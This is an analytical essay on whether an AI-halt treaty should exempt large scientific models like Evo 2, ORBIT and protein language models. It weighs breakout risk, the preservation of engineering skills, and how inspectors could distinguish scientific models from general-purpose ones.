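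Google and Meta are among the most likely entrants. They own several of the world's largest AI data centres, and both are already paying for the new biological data. In Epoch AI's survey, universities produced most of the biology models, but companies were far more prominent among the 72 that Epoch classed as notable. A company like Google or Meta could propose a very large model of the human cell, point to real medical benefits and ask for an exemption to train it on a cluster it already owned.

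Cheap chips would make such proposals easier to justify. A genome model that costs $18 million has to compete with other uses of a research budget. If computing prices fell by 90%, it would cost $1.8 million, and scientists would reasonably try ideas they now reject as wasteful. Today's lack of large scientific runs is therefore weak evidence of how many there would be under an exemption.

Governments are another source of demand. The Department of Energy's contribution to the biology programme is part of the Genesis Mission, a US government initiative to use AI in science, and draws on the department's supercomputers. In October 2025 the department, Nvidia and Oracle announced plans for Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. That equals roughly 240,000 H100s, enough to finish an Evo 2-sized run in under seven hours or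 a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days.

Solstice is the clearest sign that a state may build a frontier-sized cluster with science as its stated purpose, whatever the size of current scientific models. But protein and weather models might not fill it. Supercomputers also run simulations, and Nvidia's announcement described using Solstice to train frontier reasoning models for science, which would probably count as general-purpose and fall outside an exemption.

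A government that feared a rival would leave the treaty might also want such a machine as a legal reserve of training capacity, at a cost of $1 billion to $2 billion a year. Even if the scientists using it were sincere and their work was valuable, the government would have a reason to approve more chips than they needed.

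## Would scientific projects keep frontier engineers in practice?

A reserve of chips is useful in a breakout only if someone can run it. Large genome projects probably keep engineers in practice at most of the skills needed for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They don't yet provide practice in the reinforcement learning that follows, and ordinary protein and weather projects maintain far fewer of the relevant skills. These are inferences from published training methods. No study has measured how fast AI engineers lose their skills or how well scientific work maintains them.

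### The skills a frontier run requires

The leading American companies publish little about how they train their models, so one of the best recent guides is a Chinese paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It describes a model that uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, which works out to about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over four times the compute of Evo 2. The company estimated that the model's reasoning ability was three to six months behind that of the best closed models.

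No single chip can hold a model that large, so engineers divide the work in several ways at once. They give different examples to different groups of chips (data parallelism), spread one layer's arithmetic over several chips (tensor parallelism), put different layers on different chips (pipeline parallelism) and split long texts across chips (context parallelism). DeepSeek-V4 is also a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The experts are on different chips, so each token's data has to move between chips. DeepSeek's engineers wrote code that moves this data while the chips calculate.

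Large clusters also break down often. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a projection that a job on 131,072 GPUs would fail about every 14 minutes. Engineers usually save copies of the model during training, then reload the latest copy after a failure and repeat the lost work. In *Leto*'s test of a fast version of this method on 64 GPUs, recovery took 88 seconds. At one failure every 14 minutes, pauses of that length would waste more than a tenth of the run. Engineers also have to decide how to respond to each failure. Restarting on the same hardware fixed 73% of failures in a study of 256 GPUs, but only 22.7% across 19 large jobs at ByteDance. The two studies may not have counted failures in the same way, but the gap suggests that habits learned on a small cluster could mislead engineers on a large one.

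Chips work faster when they use fewer bits for each number, but this introduces rounding errors. Engineers need skill to judge which steps can tolerate those errors. DeepSeek's engineers halved some of the traffic between chips by rounding numbers to 16 bits before sending them, but added them up at 32 bits so that the errors wouldn't accumulate. Late in training, they also prepared the model's experts to work with 4-bit parameters.

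Sometimes the model's error suddenly jumps in the middle of a run, and engineers have to find out why. This is hard partly because a repeated run may not reproduce the problem. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. DeepSeek fixed the order of these additions so that engineers could replay a run exactly. It also had to repair a promising design for passing signals between layers, which often became unstable when many layers were stacked. Its engineers restricted how the design mixed signals so that the mixing could not amplify them.

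Trying many settings at full size is too expensive, so developers test learning rates, layer designs and data mixtures on small models and work out how the best choices change with scale. The rules for scaling up these choices differ between kinds of model, and researchers are still refining them. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), for example, is about transferring settings from smaller to larger mixture-of-experts models.

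The training data need a separate pipeline. Engineers collect trillions of tokens, remove duplicates and junk, choose how much of each source to include, and deliver the result to thousands of chips fast enough to avoid leaving them idle.

Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks and learns from a score for each attempt. DeepSeek trained specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and using software tools, then taught a single model to imitate them all. Reinforcement learning can fail in its own ways, and these failures interact with other engineering skills, such as using low-precision arithmetic. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that training was stable when the model generated its attempts in 8-bit arithmetic and learned from them in 16-bit. When the learning also used 8 bits, the model typically began to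 produce garbled text after about 100 steps, and further training did not correct it.

### What Evo 2's engineers practised

The engineers who built Evo 2, a genome model, worked much as a language-model team would. They wrote their training program, Savanna, with components from DeepSpeed, GPT-NeoX and Transformer Engine, which developers of language models also use. Brixi and colleagues list splitting training across chips in four ways (tensor, pipeline, context and data) among the main challenges. Evo 2 uses all its parameters for every DNA letter, so it gave its engineers no practice with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. Other biology projects can provide that practice, since the protein model ProGen3 is a mixture-of-experts model.

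The closest overlap is in handling very long inputs. Evo 2 can read a million letters of DNA at once, and DeepSeek-V4 can read a million tokens of text. Both teams had to cut the sequence into stretches, give each chip one stretch and pass information across the cuts. In DeepSeek-V4, each chip sends the last few entries of its stretch to the next chip, which needs them to compress its own. Evo 2's convolutions combine each letter with earlier ones, so a chip also needs data from the stretch before its own. *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents two kinds of solution, one in which pairs of chips exchange data directly and one in which all the chips exchange data together.

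Ku and his co-authors also designed the architecture, StripedHyena 2, and wrote low-level GPU code for it because standard libraries handled its convolutions poorly. StripedHyena 2 trained 1.2 to 2.9 times faster than a well-optimised Transformer, the standard design for language models. An engineer who can do this work for a DNA model could very likely do it for a language model. In some respects the project was harder than training a conventional language model, for which good code already exists.

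The team chose the design by training smaller models with different arrangements of layers, each with 7 billion parameters and trained on 400 billion letters. The best arrangement had a perplexity of 2.83, compared with 3.09 for one that used only attention (lower is better). Each test took about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the final run but enough to require approval under the draft treaty. The team also practiced extending the context to a million letters on the small model, in six stages, and then needed only three for the large one.

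Evo 2's engineers used 8-bit numbers in the layers that do most of the multiplication and kept higher precision elsewhere. DeepSeek has since gone further with 4-bit parameters, but that takes the same judgement about where rounding is safe.

Evo 2 gave its engineers less practice with failures than a frontier run would have. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, the projection that Kim and his co-authors cite implies about one failure every 15 hours on 2,048 chips, or roughly 50 in a month of training and 150 in three months. On 100,000 chips, there would be one every 18 minutes. A person can deal with failures at the first rate, but software has to handle them alone at the second. The Evo 2 team would have learned what failures look like without having to build a system that recovers from them automatically at frontier scale.

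Preparing genomic data uses many of the same methods as preparing text for a language model, but it requires different knowledge. The team downloaded 16,704 genomes of animals, plants and other complex organisms, grouped near-duplicates, kept one from each group and removed low-quality stretches. That cut an estimated 10.7 trillion letters to 7 trillion. Training on long stretches of raw genome made the model do poorly on later tasks, because most of that DNA doesn't code for proteins. The team therefore gave more weight to regions around genes. Developers of language models filter and weight web pages in much the same way, but knowing which DNA matters doesn't help them choose good text or code.

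Evo 2's training did not include reinforcement learning. Its developers came closest by having the model write DNA in chunks of 128 letters, scoring each chunk with two other models and continuing from the best. Reinforcement learning also involves generating and scoring many attempts, but it then uses the scores to update the model's parameters, which Evo 2's developers did not do. Brixi and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning with feedback from laboratory experiments may be needed to improve the model's designs. A later exempt project could therefore have good scientific reasons to use reinforcement learning.

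### ORBIT, AlphaFold and GraphCast

The ORBIT climate models ran on far more chips than Evo 2. ORBIT-2's developers combined four ways of dividing the work. They used the one that needs the most communication within single machines, where links are fastest, and the ones that need the least across the slower network. Wang and colleagues report that going from 512 to 32,768 GPUs achieved 92 to 98% of the speed-up that perfect scaling would give. Few engineers outside the largest AI companies have worked at that scale.

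Some of that experience is specific to climate. ORBIT-2 cuts a map into tiles and processes each tile almost separately, because distant places have little influence on the fine detail of local weather. Text doesn't allow this shortcut, since a word on the first page can change the meaning of a sentence on the last. The other three methods are standard in language-model training. Frontier uses AMD chips, while many AI companies use Nvidia's, so engineers would have to rewrite some low-level code.

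The largest ORBIT runs were short demonstrations, so they also gave little practice in keeping a run going for months. The developers used 16-bit arithmetic with an established method for rescaling numbers too large or too small to represent. They mostly used existing datasets, and the challenge was feeding the data to so many chips.

A typical AlphaFold or GraphCast project is much further from a frontier run. Both models have fewer than 100 million parameters, so each chip can hold a full copy and engineers mainly have to divide the training examples among the chips. By the same failure estimate, GraphCast's 32 chips would have one failure about every 39 days, which is longer than its whole training run. AlphaFold 3, which trained on 256 chips for 20 days, might have had four failures. Engineers could restart such jobs by hand.

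In the table below, "fully" means that the project's engineers had to solve about the same problem as language-model developers, though perhaps at a smaller scale. "Partly" means they had to solve an easier or noticeably different version, and "no" means they needed little or none of the skill. The ratings are judgements based on the published methods.

| Skill | Evo 2 | ORBIT and ORBIT-2 | Typical AlphaFold or GraphCast project |
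|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a model across chips | Fully | Fully | Partly |
| Recovering from hardware failures | Partly | Partly | No |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Fully | Partly | Partly |
| Diagnosing unstable training | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Choosing settings from small experiments | Fully | Partly | Partly |
| Large data pipelines | Partly | Partly | No |
| Reinforcement learning after pretraining | No | No | No |

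Evo 2's rating for unstable training is the least certain, and "fully" might be fairer. A new architecture trained for months should give engineers plenty of instability to diagnose, and Ku and his co-authors had to add a correction before some of the longer convolutions would train properly. The rating for small experiments understates what science can offer. The weather and protein researchers practised this skill when they trained families of small models to predict the performance of larger ones, though much of that work would need no exemption.

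### Who moves between general and scientific laboratories

The best-known case of a frontier AI engineer working on a scientific model is Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who worked on Evo 2 during a sabbatical. According to Arc Institute, he worked on getting a model to process large amounts of DNA quickly. He is an author of both the Evo 2 preprint and the paper on its architecture. Someone who had built language models could evidently contribute to a genome model within months.

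That is weaker evidence for the worry about breakout than it first appears, because it shows that frontier skills are useful in science, not that scientific work keeps those skills fresh. Brockman did return to OpenAI, but his absence was too short for him to have forgotten much.

Other members of the team also worked on AI both inside and outside biology. Nvidia's *Understanding the Language of Life's Biomolecules Across Evolution at a New Scale* credits Michael Poli, a founding scientist at Liquid AI, which develops general-purpose models, and Brandon Yang, a co-founder of the voice AI company Cartesia. Three of the core contributors to Evo 2 worked at Nvidia. But two of the lead researchers, Garyk Brixi and Eric Nguyen, were doctoral students in genetics and bioengineering. This matters because today's frontier engineers would retire during a halt that lasts decades, and projects like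 Evo 2 would train their successors.

The team behind the ESM protein models has stayed together through three employers. It began at Meta, which disbanded it in 2023. Former members founded EvolutionaryScale and released ESM3 the following year, and in late 2025 the company became part of Biohub. If tacit know-how belongs to teams as much as to individuals, keeping a group together like this is a good way to preserve it. However, this team worked on proteins throughout, so its history doesn't show how easily people switch between proteins and chatbots.

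Periodic Labs, a start-up founded in 2025, comes closer to showing that. One founder, Liam Fedus, had led post-training at OpenAI, which includes reinforcement learning. The other, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, had worked on the materials model GNoME at Google DeepMind. The company wants to build AI scientists that learn from experiments in automated laboratories. These laboratories could provide the experimental feedback that Evo 2's developers want, and using it could give engineers practice in the one skill that none of the projects in the table exercised. A treaty may well not count this work as narrow science.

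### How many engineers could science employ?

To estimate how many people build frontier models, Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in six technical reports and announcements. The total was 2,708, which they raised to about 5,000 to allow for companies, such as Anthropic and xAI, that don't publish enough detail. The scientific teams are much smaller:

| Project | Named contributors or authors |
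|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 559 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 199 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 177 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 168 |
| Evo 2 | 52, including 22 core contributors |
| ORBIT-2 | 16 |

These lists are only roughly comparable. A company may credit people who tested the product or negotiated for data, and Evo 2's authors include biologists, a medical researcher and specialists in interpreting models. The paper on Evo 2's architecture has 16 authors, which is probably a better guide to how many people worked on the large-scale engineering.

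Employing 5,000 people would take almost 100 projects of Evo 2's size, at 52 people each. Published biology models have reached that size about once a year, so science could not employ the whole frontier workforce without a surge in demand, which an exemption might create.

Scientific projects wouldn't have to employ many engineers to preserve the ability to build frontier models. Scher and colleagues think that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development, and nine or ten engineering teams the size of Evo 2's could employ everyone in David Luan's estimate. That estimate is one executive's opinion, and it covers only people fit to lead a project with a giant budget, who would need other staff to build a model. But even the larger teams in the table suggest that a government planning a breakout could manage with a few hundred people. Three Chinese developers each credited fewer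 than 200 people for models that came close to the frontier.

Most scientific projects would not employ frontier engineers. Universities build most of the published biology models, and Epoch AI found that most of these models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. A doctoral student adapting a protein model on a few chips does not need an engineer who can run 2,048, and a university could rarely pay one. The risk is therefore concentrated in a few large projects, mostly at companies, national laboratories and well-funded institutes.

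These projects could also spread skills across borders. Of the biology models whose organisations Epoch AI could identify, 29% came from international collaborations. If that pattern held for the largest runs, an exempt project could teach frontier methods to engineers from a country that had never had them. But foreign colleagues would also be well placed to notice if a host government began to redirect the work.

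### What practice would do to breakout time

Evo 2 gives a rough idea of how much inexperience can slow a training run. On a cluster of 100,000 H100s, a breakout run of 10^26 FLOP would take 29 days at 40% utilisation, but 84 days at the 14% that Evo 2 seems to have averaged. The Evo 2 team was also experimenting with a new architecture, so an unpractised team training a standard one might do better. Still, inexperience could plausibly slow even a talented, well-supported team by a factor of two or three.

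The larger delay would come before the run, while an unpractised team rebuilt its software and relearned how to use the cluster. Nobody knows how long that would take. If it took six months, and a team fresh from training a large genome model needed one month to switch its code and data to text, the unpractised team would finish pretraining in almost nine months and the practised team in about two. *Agreements Have a Clock* states that monitoring must rise in inverse proportion to breakout time. By that rule, exempting the genome project would more than quadruple the monitoring needed. If relearning took only one month, the unpractised team would finish in about four months, and the exemption would roughly double the monitoring needed.

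Neither figure includes reinforcement learning, which the genome team would not have practised either. If it took both teams another four months, the relative gap would shrink to about 13 months against six in the slow case, and eight against six in the fast one. An exemption that allowed reinforcement learning in large scientific models would shorten that delay for the practised team.

How long relearning takes depends on how much of the skill is tacit. Much of the skill is now public. DeepSeek has described its methods in detail, and the Evo 2 team has released its training code, including the parts that divide the model across chips. Even reinforcement learning, the least settled of the skills, has a manual of more than 560 pages, *What Broke & Why* (2026), with chapters on reading a training dashboard, the ways a run can collapse and the trouble that 8-bit arithmetic causes for mixture-of-experts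 models. The draft treaty would also let people keep using existing AI models, which can write and debug much of the code.

Some of the skill can be maintained on small clusters, too. Kim and his co-authors, all at the University of Texas at Austin, built a system that recovers from failures 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best existing methods. The larger of the two clusters they tested it on had 72 GPUs, and they used a simulation to estimate how it would perform on 131,072. A simulation can't reproduce every unexpected problem on a real cluster of that size, but a country could maintain the core of this expertise without owning one.

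These points suggest that relearning would take months rather than years, at least early in a halt. The case for a longer delay rests mainly on the history of the atomic bomb and on Luan's remark about how few people can be trusted with a large run. If written instructions were enough, there should be far more of those people, since Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI conferences draw about 70,000 attendees. But the shortage may partly reflect how few organisations can afford such runs, because people can't prove they could lead one until they get the chance.

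A treaty without any exemption would also leave engineers with a good deal of practice. The cap limits total operations, but much of what an engineer learns depends on the number of chips and the code. An approved run of just under 10^24 FLOP would occupy 2,048 H100s for about two weeks and, by the failure estimate above, break down more than 20 times. The ORBIT demonstration ran on 49,152 GPUs but used too few operations to need approval. Companies still serving existing models would have to keep splitting them across chips and running them at low precision.

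The exemption would allow longer training runs, which give engineers more experience of failures and instability. It would also bring budgets large enough to keep teams together, which is probably more important. Engineers can practise most of the techniques on runs below the cap, but nobody will employ a hundred of them for years without a large model to train.

### Employment as protection against defection

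On the other hand, frontier engineers who lose their jobs under a halt might join a secret project or move to a country outside the treaty that wants to catch up. An exempt genome project would give them a salary, interesting problems and colleagues who would notice if they suddenly left.

Governments faced a similar problem when the Soviet Union collapsed. The International Science and Technology Center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work and kept them in contact with foreign colleagues. It grew out of an American programme to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons of mass destruction. Scher and colleagues cite the Center as a precedent for tracking where AI researchers work and for combining incentives with penalties, although they give no evidence of how many scientists it kept from selling their knowledge. The United States also tried to draw experts away with a 1992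 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states who had nuclear, chemical, biological or other high-technology expertise.

The precedent supports paying AI engineers, but it doesn't show that they should keep training large models. Russia already had nuclear weapons, so keeping its scientists at home did little to change what Russia could build. But an American or Chinese engineer who stays home to work on an exempt project is available to one of the governments best able to break out. Visas wouldn't solve this, because an engineer who moved from one country to the other would only take the capability there.

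AI engineers also have better alternatives than Soviet weapons scientists had. Most could find well-paid work in ordinary software, in running existing AI models or in scientific projects that use a few dozen chips. These jobs would remove much of the financial motive to defect while letting some of the riskier skills fade. They might not satisfy the few people who most want to train giant models, and those are the people a secret project would try hardest to recruit. A large exempt project for them could be worth the shorter breakout time, especially if foreign inspectors and colleagues worked alongside them. The center paid experts for work other than building weapons, and the nearest equivalent for the other several thousand engineers is a job that doesn't involve running thousands of chips as one machine.

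## Can a scientific model be told apart from a general-purpose one?

An exemption for science works only if inspectors can recognise a scientific model. Weather models and structure predictors are easy to recognise because they can take in and produce only scientific data. Models of protein and DNA sequences work much like language models, but inspectors can identify them by their training data. Models that combine scientific data with text are harder to classify, because there is no natural line between scientific and general-purpose ones. General-purpose models have also begun to do some of the work of protein models, which makes the distinction less clear.

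### Models that handle only scientific data

GraphCast's input and output are both numbers, such as temperatures and wind speeds. It has no vocabulary, so it can't read a question or write an answer. AlphaFold can't do these things either. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) observe that specialist protein models all turn a fixed kind of input into a fixed kind of output, and that none can follow an instruction in ordinary language.

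An inspector could confirm that a model is scientific rather than general-purpose by reading the code for its inputs and outputs. To turn the weather model GraphCast into a chatbot, a developer would have to replace both and train the network on text, which would amount to starting again. An exemption could still carry a risk of breakout even if inspectors classified every model correctly, because a team that has trained a harmless weather model keeps the cluster and skills needed to train a general-purpose one above the cap.

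Protein language models are closer to chatbots because researchers borrowed their methods from language modelling. *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (2026) lists the text architecture behind each protein model it compares. ESM-2, for example, uses the design of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and learns by filling in hidden amino acids as BERT filled in hidden words. ProGen2 and ProtGPT2 learn to predict the next item in a sequence, as chatbots do. Evo 2's engineers used some of the same training software as language-model developers.

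Training data can separate these models from general-purpose ones, even though architecture and code can't. A DNA file consists almost entirely of four letters and a protein file of about twenty, so a short program could tell either from English. A model trained only on such files won't be able to write an essay, even if its design closely resembles a chatbot's.

### Models that mix science with text

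Some developers put amino acids and words into the same vocabulary, so that one network processes both. *AMix-2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Tsinghua University, describes one such model, which can design proteins and reason about them in words. Others attach a protein model to a language model. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* describes a system that passes ESM3's numerical representation of a protein to Qwen3, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, which explains step by step what the protein probably does.

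BioReason-Pro was also trained with reinforcement learning, which judged its outputs against experimental findings about known proteins. A large exempt project of this kind would therefore give engineers practice in reinforcement learning, the one frontier skill that the Evo 2 and ORBIT projects did not use.

OpenAI has also built a mixed model, GPT-4b micro. It started with a smaller version of its general-purpose GPT-4o, then trained it mostly on protein sequences, with some biological text and structural data. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* reports that during development larger models and datasets brought predictable gains, much as they do for language models. The model could also use prompts of up to 64,000 tokens, a length ordinary for chatbots but new for a protein model.

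Calpha, from November 2026, is better documented. Liu and colleagues built it from Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model with 9 billion parameters, by adding amino acids to its vocabulary and supplying it with features from a version of ESM-2. When a user asks for a protein's structure, the language model outputs a marker that activates a separate structure predictor. The predictor receives information about the protein only through the language model. The language model still answers ordinary questions in text.

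The researchers trained the language model on 2 billion tokens. Protein tasks made up 75% of the language data, and the rest was general text and reasoning. Calpha is still a general-purpose model, even though most of this data was scientific. On 350 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, its accuracy fell only from 77.4% to 70.3%. It had learned most of its general abilities before the protein training began, so an inspector who looked only at the protein data would have missed them.

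The protein training was also tiny. Leaving out the structure predictor, it took about:

6 × (9 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^9) ≈ 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about 1% of the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval, so a scientist who adapts an existing language model in this way would not need an exemption. The concern is a much larger model that a laboratory trains on both kinds of data from the start.

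When a model is trained on both scientific data and text, the amount of text matters more than its share of the data. Suppose a laboratory had permission for a run of 10^25 FLOP and trained on 90% DNA and 10% text. The text would account for 10^24 FLOP, as much as a developer could use to train a text-only model under the cap.

Scientists have good reasons to want text in these models. Liu and colleagues hope that a future version of Calpha will draw on the literature, or revise a predicted structure after reasoning about why it is wrong. So far, the language model hasn't improved the predictions. On the main test set, Calpha's structures had an average TM-score of 0.81, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.87 for the specialist model ESMFold. The researchers found no gain over giving ESM-2's features directly to the structure predictor in any of their comparisons, and Calpha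 did worse for proteins of 300 to 600 amino acids. Excluding text from large exempt models would therefore do little to reduce the accuracy of structure prediction today, although that could change.

### Protein design by GPT-6

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five human proteins and designed small proteins to attach to them. The company Onava made and tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding.

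All five targets had at least one hit, but according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, 18 of the hits were for IL-17A and only one was for TrkA. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, but a specialist model, SolubleMPNN, chose the amino acids, and two more, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, helped select the candidates for the laboratory. The 10.9% is therefore a result for a general-purpose model working with specialist ones.

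In a second set of tests, the model wrote amino-acid sequences for structures that were already known. For the target MDM2, 85% of its designs bound, and for VEGF-A, 62% did. It also redesigned parts of antibodies. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) reports that 128 of 182 redesigned nanobodies (small antibodies) bound, as did 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies. These success rates are much higher than those for the small binding proteins, probably because the model didn't have to invent a shape.

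| Task | OpenAI model | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Designing small binding proteins, laboratory hit rate | GPT-6.2, with specialist help: 10.9% | RFdiffusion: 19% |
| Designing a protein around a required feature (MotifBench) | Internal model: 43.7% | RFdiffusion: 27.8% |
| Predicting how molecules fit together (PoseBusters) | GPT-6.2: 93% | DiffDock-L: 50% |
| Predicting a structure from its sequence, average TM-score | Best internal model: 0.38 | ESMFold2: 0.93 |

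The comparison in the first row is loose because RFdiffusion's 19% comes from its original paper, not a side-by-side test. The score in the second row belongs to an unreleased model, and GPT-6.2 itself scored slightly below RFdiffusion, as 凤凰网 notes. Some of the benchmark scores may partly reflect memorisation, since the test structures were public.

The last row shows a large gap, and Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked four frontier chat models to write out protein structures without tools. The models' average TM-scores were between 0.15 and 0.22, only slightly above the 0.14 to 0.15 for random chains. OpenAI's results also don't establish the medical value of its designs because, as Faisal points out, they include no data on how tightly the proteins bind, how potent they are or whether they are toxic.

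### Protein sequences in Claude's training

Anthropic's Claude models seem to have learned about proteins more directly. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave language models the beginning of a protein and asked for the next amino acids. The test used 668 proteins from bacteria and archaea, which are single-celled organisms similar to bacteria. The proteins came from 167 families with unknown functions, no solved structures and at most three papers each. Tu chose obscure proteins because papers often print the sequences of famous ones, and a model might simply recite them.

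The test cut each protein at five points and scored the first amino acid the model wrote after each cut. Tu then repeated the test with the amino acids shuffled, because a model can do better than chance just by guessing the common ones. Shuffling preserves how often each amino acid appears but destroys the order, so any difference between the two scores reflects knowledge of real sequences.

Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones. The table gives this difference for some of the models tested.

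| Model | Type | Real minus shuffled accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General-purpose | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B | Protein | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B | Protein | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General-purpose | 27.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | General-purpose | 14.9 |
| ESMC 600M | Protein | 13.0 |
| ESM-2 650M | Protein | 7.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | General-purpose | 2.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | General-purpose | 0.9 |

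None of the 14 general-purpose models from other developers scored above 3 points. The Claude models also did better on larger protein families, as protein language models do, which suggests that they learned from sequence databases. They could still predict 56 proteins that had no close relatives among earlier ones and first became public in August 2026, after the models' training data ended. They had evidently learned patterns that apply to new proteins, not just memorised old ones.

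The test is harder for the ESM models, which normally see the amino acids on both sides of a gap. With both sides visible, ESM-2's score rose to 34.6, still well below Fable 5.2's. More importantly, the largest protein model Tu tested had 10 billion parameters, so the results don't show that Fable 5.2 would beat the full ESM3, with 98 billion, or Profluent's unreleased ProGen3, with 46 billion. Predicting the next amino acid is also only one skill. ESM-2's plateau on mutations suggests that getting better at it doesn't necessarily make a model more useful to a biologist.

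A general-purpose model could learn from protein databases with little extra training. ESMC's 2.8 billion training sequences contain roughly 840 billion amino acids, so one pass through them would add only about 2.5% to DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion training tokens.

A model may not even need such data to be useful for protein design. Both versions of GPT-6.2 in Tu's test scored below 3 points, which suggests they learned little from raw sequences, yet OpenAI used GPT-6.2 to design proteins that bind. The Japanese news site らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the models appear to draw on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. An inspector therefore can't judge what a general-purpose model can do in science just by looking for scientific data in its training set.

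### What this means for an exemption

These results weaken the case for exempting some protein models, because biologists could presumably keep using GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 during a halt. A laboratory that wanted to train a protein language model above the cap would have to explain what the new model could do that these models and existing protein models could not.

Specialist models still clearly lead in structure prediction, but AlphaFold 3 and ESMFold2 show that this work doesn't need training runs above the cap. Genome models may now have a stronger claim to an exemption than protein models, since the training runs for Evo 2 and EDEN were above the cap and neither Tu nor OpenAI tested general-purpose models on whole genomes.

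Scientists still have reasons not to rely on general-purpose models. They can't freely inspect or retrain a company's closed model, and the company might withdraw it. A frozen model also wouldn't keep up with new discoveries. GPT-6.2's hits depended partly on specialist models, so general-purpose AI has not yet replaced them even in the work OpenAI chose to present.

The results also make it easier to present a general-purpose model as a scientific one. Anthropic could truthfully say that Fable 5.2 predicts amino acids better than the open protein language models in Tu's test. If a treaty exempted any model that was good at science, Fable 5.2 would qualify despite its abilities in coding and AI research. Regulators should therefore ask what else a model can do. Asking whether it can generate language, as the European Commission does, would separate Fable 5.2 from ESM-2, but would also classify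 Calpha and BioReason-Pro as general-purpose.

### What an inspector could check

Training data is the best place to start, especially for models that should be trained on no text. An inspector could count how many tokens of each kind a run will process, including repeats, and read samples from each source. For a mixed model, this would show how much text the developer plans to use and whether it is about biology or other subjects. The treaty would have to decide how much text is too much.

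The code would show what the model can take in and produce, and whether training starts from scratch or from an existing model. Calpha's documentation is a good example of what to ask for. For each component, Liu and colleagues list the source of its parameters, the stages in which they trained it and whether the finished system uses it. An inspector reading that list would see immediately that the project contains a 9-billion-parameter general-purpose model.

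Inspectors could also test what a model produces. A few hundred questions were enough to show that Calpha kept most of its general knowledge. Tu's method could probably work in reverse for a model supposedly trained only on proteins or DNA. The inspector would give the model real and shuffled text. If it predicted the real text much better, it had probably been trained on text.

However, outside tests depend on the model answering the requests. Tu had to leave Claude Sonnet 4.5 out of the results because it refused 97% of one type of request. A failed test is also weaker evidence than a passed one, because the model might show the ability with a different prompt.

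Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, would help with both problems. With access to a checkpoint, inspectors can measure the model's predictions directly instead of relying on its answers. They can also see when an ability appears. If a supposed genome model suddenly improved at predicting English halfway through training, inspectors would have reason to ask the developer why. Tu's scores for successive Claude models show an ability emerging over a longer period, from about 1 point for Opus 4.6 to 9 for Opus 4.7 and 27 for Opus 5.5.

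Inspectors could go further and repeat a short stretch of training from one checkpoint, using the declared data and code, to see whether they arrive at the next one. This would be stronger evidence than the developer's description, but small rounding differences could complicate the comparison if the developer had not designed the run for exact replay. DeepSeek's engineers have already made exact replay possible for their own debugging. Repeating 1% of a run like Evo 2's would take about eight hours on 2,048 chips at 40% utilisation.

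Patterns of chip use are probably the weakest way to tell a scientific model from a general-purpose one. A protein model and a language model with the same architecture do nearly the same arithmetic, so their chip use should look very similar from outside. Traffic between chips may help inspectors distinguish training from serving a finished model. Records of chip use are more useful for checking whether the declared runs account for all of a cluster's time.

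That kind of accounting has become a focus of recent proposals for slowing AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any restriction short of switching off the chips requires companies to report how they use their compute and auditors to verify the reports. Otherwise, a company could do prohibited work on chips that nobody monitors. The same reasoning applies to an exempt laboratory. Approving the genome run would achieve little if nobody knew what the laboratory's other chips were doing.

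### How hard it is to classify a workload

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies spend less of their compute on making AI more capable and more on serving customers and safety research. In its example, a company cuts the share spent on capabilities from 66% to 20%. To verify a change like that, someone has to decide which computing jobs count as capabilities work.

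Each company would log every job. For research jobs, the log would include the owner, chips, time, code and datasets, and any other jobs the job started. The company would convert the chip-hours to a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into "capabilities" and "non-capabilities" work. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities projects, and an outside auditor would check them.

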